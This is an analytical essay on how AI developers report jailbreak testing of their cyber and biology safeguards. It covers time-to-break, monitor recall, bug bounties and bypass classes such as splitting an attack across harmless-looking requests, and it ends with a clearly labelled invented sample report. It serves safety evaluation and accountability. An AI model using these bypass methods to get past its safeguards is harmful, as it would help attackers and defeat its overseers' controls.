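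The 0 percent figure is less informative because it applies only to a jailbreak that OpenAI had already studied and fixed. OpenAI also doesn't say how many tasks it ran. By the 3/n bound, the true rate could be up to 0.2 percent if it ran all 1,507 tasks in CyberGym, and higher if it ran fewer.

AISI then attacked the same safeguards over several rounds, and OpenAI improved them in response. In every round, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, often within hours. Some worked throughout long agent tasks, including finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, and didn't seem to reduce the model's abilities. So even after the huge automated search, the safeguards could not hold off these experts for long.

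AISI could read the written reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, and the classifiers' labels as they appeared. An ordinary attacker has none of this and would probably need longer. The card doesn't estimate how much longer, though OpenAI could have asked one of the four private firms that tested the safeguards for more than a month to start from ordinary accounts.

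OpenAI is careful about what it claims to have fixed. It says that it mitigated all the private firms' findings before launch, but only that it "has worked to reproduce and mitigate" AISI's specific jailbreaks. It adds that AISI expects further testing to find similar ones. That warning is the most useful sentence in the section, because readers can see from it that they should treat the weakness as unresolved.

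Few readers will get that far. The card begins with a list of the six most important things to know about the model, one of which is about safeguard testing. That item mentions the 700,000 hours and OpenAI's promise to fix reported jailbreaks, but leaves out AISI's results. Someone who reads only the list will trust the safeguards more than the evidence justifies.

### What OpenAI's monitors miss

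GPT-5.6 has a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a slower model then blocks the answer or lets it through. OpenAI measured the monitor's recall, the share of dangerous examples it catches, on a deliberately difficult set.

| | Prompts | Answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7 percent | 89.7 percent | 94.8 percent |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9 percent | 79.8 percent | 80.6 percent |

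The monitor therefore missed about one in five of the cyber examples. These examples included borderline cases, so the monitor would probably do better on ordinary misuse. It might do worse against a jailbreak designed to evade it.

The overall figures also suggest that the prompt and answer checks tend to miss the same examples. Suppose a flag on either the prompt or the answer counts as a catch. If the misses were unrelated, the monitor would catch 1 − (0.251 × 0.202), or about 95 percent, of the cyber examples. It caught 80.6 percent, less than one percentage point more than by checking answers alone. Checking both helped more in biology.

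OpenAI gives no false-positive rate with these figures. It reports that the new cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier ones, and admits that they cause friction for harmless users. Without knowing how much of the blocked activity was harmful, readers can't tell whether the new safeguards catch ten times as much misuse or mostly block more harmless activity.

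The biology results don't show how long OpenAI's safeguards would delay a novice. OpenAI says it is most worried about novices who keep probing for help over many steps, and that refusals and bans should slow them down, but for biology it reports only refusal rates and recall. AISI's reported jailbreaks were all for cyberattacks, and the card doesn't state whether AISI attacked the biology safeguards.

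OpenAI reports that without its classifiers, GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 94.3 percent of the most severe biology prompts, down from 95.8 percent for GPT-5.5. It also refused fewer harmless ones, 1.1 percent compared with 8.3 percent. Because OpenAI published both changes, readers can weigh the decline in safe responses against the drop in unnecessary refusals.

### How long Fable 5 held out

In the summary of its June card, Anthropic describes breaking Fable 5's cyber safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". In the robustness section, Anthropic says it expects the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, which is a much better statement because outsiders can check it.

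AISI's test is a partial check. Its red-teamers attacked the launch version of the safeguards by hand and with automated tools. Within a few hours they found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days they had extended it to agent tasks, where it sometimes got the model to take several malicious steps. They were still trying to get the model to complete long tasks reliably when Anthropic released it.

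Whether the prediction held depends on what counts as a break. If one harmful answer is enough, the safeguards failed on the first day. If a break requires a complete agent attack, the safeguards were not broken, but the test Anthropic reports had lasted only two or three days. Anthropic should have defined a break in the prediction.

AISI needed days for Fable 5 and hours for GPT-5.6, but it says these times don't measure Fable 5's relative strength, because the testing period was short and it had to adapt its methods to long agent tasks. Anthropic prints AISI's statement in full, including these caveats, and other developers should do the same with their testers' statements. The statement doesn't list what AISI could see during the test, whereas OpenAI's card does.

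### A thousand hours on a stand-in

Anthropic also ran a bug bounty with Gray Swan that paid people to attack its safeguards. By 5 June the public part had received about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates took around 1,000 hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but two people found jailbreaks that worked on a single task. For 1,000 hours, the earlier formula for a search without a success gives a lower bound of about 330 hours per universal jailbreak.

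But those participants were attacking Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that Anthropic had given similar safeguards. The private part of the bounty used Fable 5 itself and received only 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded. If each submission took as long as an attempt in the public part, they total about 20 hours of work, which gives a floor of about 7 hours. The real total could be higher, since a submission may have taken more work than an attempt.

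Anthropic discloses the difference between the models and several other limits. Participants couldn't heavily automate their attacks or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. The private contest's identity checks and short duration also limited the number of attempts. These disclosures allow readers to discount the result accordingly.

Results from the other testers also depend heavily on what they tried:

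- An unnamed partner tried 30 public jailbreaks on single harmful requests, and none worked. AISI, using an attack it developed itself, got answers to such requests within hours.
- Trajectory Labs got the stand-in model to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. It had developed its method against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version.
- 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get ransomware written and failed.
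- ALICE found inconsistent blocking of borderline requests but couldn't get the model to complete any of the set tasks.

The first two results are the most informative pair because they show that ready-made attacks failed, while people who adapted their methods made progress. A summary that quoted only the 0 percent would badly mislead readers, even though the figure is accurate.

Anthropic's automated attacker completed 5 percent of a set of short cyber tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57 percent for Opus 4.8 with its ordinary safeguards. The attacker could take up to 400 turns and go back after a block. Anthropic chose tasks that older models could usually do, so a failure probably means the safeguards worked, not that the task was too hard. This is strong evidence of improvement, even though Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks.

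In a separate test, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts to write exploits for flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, after 27 turns on average. A report should also state what the model had produced by then, because the user keeps any answers given before a block.

Anthropic reports that Fable 5 declined only 0.01 percent of harmless requests through the programming interface and 0.49 percent on Anthropic's website. But these requests cover 16 policy areas, and when a classifier flags a request, an older model usually answers instead. The refusal rates may therefore not include security workers who got a weaker answer. That could be why the rates fit so poorly with security workers' complaints at launch.

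### Which later claims changed

Anthropic corrected the June card twice that month. The changelog entries cover matters such as spelling, benchmark settings, and a safeguard against helping competitors build AI models, but none adds a final result from AISI. Fable 5 returned from its suspension with a new cyber classifier, so the card's cyber results describe safeguards that were in public use for only about three days.

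OpenAI made its own figures harder to apply by reusing model names. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for an August update, reports that ChatGPT received new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna while other products kept the July versions, and that the new versions have the same set of safeguards. But some of Sol's classifiers read the model's internal activity, and OpenAI explains in the July card that it has to train and tune these separately for each model. So even if the design is the same, the July test results don't necessarily apply to the new versions. The August card's jailbreak test covers the model without its full safeguards, and its contents page lists no new red-teaming of the whole system.

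Two cards from September 2026 show how OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting developed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, its highest level, for cyber capability. Anthropic's card covers Claude Fable 5.1. The table compares what the two cards report about jailbreaks and false refusals.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | The model with its safeguards | Fable 5.1 itself, no longer a stand-in |
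| ASR and denominator | No exploits from known cyber jailbreaks; number of tries missing | Useful answers to 2 of 200 questions |
| Time-to-break | Missing | No universal jailbreak in about 74 hours |
| Attack cost | Missing | Missing |
| Bypasses found | New jailbreaks, since mitigated; kinds missing | Splitting a task into harmless-looking parts |
| False refusals | 4.7 percent of harmless biology requests | Fewer than Fable 5 on defensive coding, more than Opus 5 |
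| Outside testers | SecureBio and four unnamed firms | Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and Gray Swan |

### Astra's better scores

OpenAI reports about 200,000 processor hours for one part of its automated search on Astra, compared with 700,000 for GPT-5.6. The lower figure doesn't mean that OpenAI tested Astra less, because it counts only the computing used by the model under attack, not the attacker's, and OpenAI's attack software had become more efficient. These figures can't be compared even though they come from the same company, which is another reason not to use search effort as a measure of safeguard strength.

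*Path to Astra* reports that Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap may exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI notes in the card that it built a similar set of tests from prompts designed to jailbreak earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly. Half of the prompts in that similar set came from an attacker OpenAI had not used in training, to check that Astra hadn't just learned to recognise familiar attacks.

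SecureBio's results are easier to interpret. Astra refused 82.9 percent of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell by about half. Astra also blocked 4.7 percent of harmless requests, up from 1 percent. OpenAI printed the results for both kinds of request and specified that Astra's safeguards were on, which SecureBio's summary had left unclear for GPT-5.6 Sol.

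The weakest part is the result from the four private firms. OpenAI writes that the firms found no jailbreaks that met its criteria, which require a technique to unlock forbidden behavior without making the model much less capable. It doesn't say how many hours the firms spent or how many lesser jailbreaks they found. The section on jailbreak testing also has no entry for AISI, whose results were the most revealing part of the GPT-5.6 card. Readers can't tell from that section whether AISI tested Astra's safeguards and, if so, what it found.

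### From "universal" to "critical"

In the June card, Anthropic reported whether testers had found universal jailbreaks. In September, it emphasized a different claim, that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. One example it gives of a critical jailbreak is a universal one that is easy to find and turn into an attack, on a model that greatly helps attackers.

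This claim is much easier to make. A universal jailbreak that took experts a week to find would probably not count as critical, because few attackers could find it. Anthropic says the claim also holds for Fable 5, the model for which AISI found a jailbreak within hours. Both statements can be true, so readers learn very little from "no critical jailbreak" about what experts can do. Anthropic used nearly the same sentence three weeks later in its summary for Claude Opus 5.5.

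The details further on in the Fable 5.1 card are much better. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on it, sent more than 6,500 requests and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic accounts for all of them:

- In one, Fable 5.1 found and repaired a flaw, which Anthropic's policy allows.
- In six, the testers split an attack into requests that looked defensive or educational, but never got a working exploit.
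- In four, they split the attack in the same way and did get one, with a weaker model doing the most dangerous steps.

Of everything in these cards, this comes closest to an entry in a list of bypass classes. It names the mechanism, gives the number of cases and explains how far each one got, without including a prompt that anyone could copy. Anthropic doesn't count the four exploits as failures, because its policy allowed each request and it expects that weaker models could do the same unaided. It could have tested that expectation by giving the weaker model the same four tasks alone. Until someone runs that test, a fair reader would record the class as open and its severity as unknown.

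Anthropic also improved its automated test by removing two tasks that no longer worked and adding seven. It then reran the older models so that the comparison with Fable 5 would be fair. On that test, the two models are about equally robust.

Later claims refer back to that result. Anthropic described Opus 5.5's cyber safeguards as comparably robust to those of Fable 5.1. *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*, by Goel, reports the company's claims that Fable 5.2, released in November, has cyber and biology safeguards as robust as Fable 5.1's and fewer unnecessary blocks. Small losses can add up over a chain of such comparisons. If each "comparable" model took 10 percent less time to break than the one before, Fable 5.2 would take only 81 percent as long to break as Fable 5. A developer can show the total loss by giving a figure for each model or by comparing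 every new model with the same old one.

### A sample report

The report below fits on about one page. Cedar, its developer, its testers and every figure are invented.

| **INVENTED EXAMPLE** | **Cedar 2: strength of cyber misuse safeguards** |
|---|---|
| Date | 14 May 2027. Do not rely on these figures after 14 August 2027, or after we change the safeguards or a much better attack method becomes public. |
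| Verdict | We released Cedar 2 because it met the threshold we set on 4 January: professionals with ordinary accounts must need at least 40 working hours to find a universal jailbreak. An earlier version failed at 9 hours, and we delayed the release by five weeks. |
| Scope | Help with breaking into computers, including exploits and ransomware. "Universal" means completing at least 8 of 10 harmful agent tasks. |
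| Attacker | One person or a small group, with up to $20,000 and four weeks. We make no claim about state-backed teams. |
| System tested | Model 2.0 with safeguard version 7, as sold to the public. The results do not apply to customised models or our programme for security firms. |
| ASR | An adaptive automated attack completed 9 of 150 harmful tasks within 20 tries each (6 percent; 95 percent interval 3 to 11 percent), and 1 of 150 on the first try. In all, 21 of 3,000 attempts succeeded. Without a jailbreak, none of the 150 tasks succeeded in 20 tries. People checked every success and 300 random failures, and found no errors. |
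| Time-to-break | Two professionals with ordinary accounts took 62 working hours in total. A government team that could see classifier scores took 11. A newcomer given the finished technique needed 40 minutes. |
| Attack cost | $1,900 in requests and computing for the 62-hour search, plus 23 banned accounts. Labour is extra. |
| Known bypasses | *Gradual escalation:* high severity. We blocked the technique on 2 May, but 1 of 12 variants still works. *Splitting a task across conversations:* medium severity, open. Our classifiers cannot yet connect separate conversations. We expect a fix in July. *False claims of permission:* low severity. No working variant known after 12 tries on 6 May. |
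| Known misuse | None found in our records up to 10 May. |
| False refusals | 84 of 2,000 harmless requests from working security staff (4.2 percent), with the same safeguard version. |
| Outside testing | Northgate Testing, which we paid, did the 62-hour search. A government institute, which we did not pay, did the 11-hour one. Both chose their own tasks. We could remove confidential details from their findings but removed none. |
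| Withheld | The wording of all techniques, and the name and mechanism of one further open bypass of medium severity. Few people know it and we have no fix. The government institute has read the details and agrees that the figures above take it into account. We will name the class by 31 July, fixed or not. We withheld nothing for commercial reasons. |
| Not tested | Tasks longer than 200 steps, and attackers who buy verified accounts. |

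### How a buyer would read it

A bank that wants to give Cedar to its software developers would probably look at false refusals first, because its staff will encounter them every week. If they send 1,000 harmless security requests a day, the system will block about 42. The bank's requests may differ from those in the test, so it should try a few hundred of its own before signing.

Next the bank would check that the results apply to the version it is buying. If its security team joins the programme for security firms, the results won't apply to that team's access, and the bank will need a separate report. The figures would also expire about nine months before the end of a one-year contract. The bank could require a new report every quarter and a notice whenever the developer changes the safeguards.

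The open bypasses matter more if the bank plans to offer its own customers a chatbot built on Cedar. One customer could split an attack across several conversations, and the developer might respond by banning the bank's account. OpenAI lets business customers attach an identifier to each of their users so that OpenAI can act against one user instead of the whole business. The bank should ask whether Cedar's developer offers something similar.

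If a competitor advertises "no universal jailbreak found", the bank should ask how long its testers searched, what access they had, and what they counted as universal.

### How a regulator would read it

A regulator would start with the verdict and check the developer's records to confirm that it set the threshold in January. The disclosed failure counts in the developer's favour, because it shows that the threshold could delay a release.

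The regulator's statisticians would be less convinced by the 62 hours, because they come from a single jailbreak. If testers find jailbreaks at a constant rate, a first success after 62 hours is consistent with an average as low as 62 / 3.00, or about 21 hours. That is well below the threshold of 40 hours, so the developer has not shown that most searches would take long enough.

Even the improvement from 9 to 62 hours could be luck. Under the same assumption, if both versions were equally strong, the chance that the second search would take at least 62/9 times as long as the first is:

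> 1 / (1 + 62/9) = about 13 percent

A 13 percent chance is too high to dismiss, although the developer's changes make a real improvement more likely. The regulator could ask for several more searches by different teams.

A newcomer could use the finished technique in 40 minutes, so the regulator would also ask how quickly the developer blocked earlier techniques and who has copies of this one.

The government team's 11 hours raise a different concern. Cedar's developer makes no claim about state-backed attackers, who might obtain inside information or build a copy of the classifier to practise on. A regulator responsible for power stations can't accept that gap just because the report discloses it. The regulator might require tighter access for some users, or tests against a better-funded team.

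The regulator can check the developer's description of the withheld bypass by asking the government institute for the details, then decide whether "medium" is fair. On 31 July, it can see whether the developer has named the class. If the developer hasn't, the regulator knows which item is missing and whom to ask.
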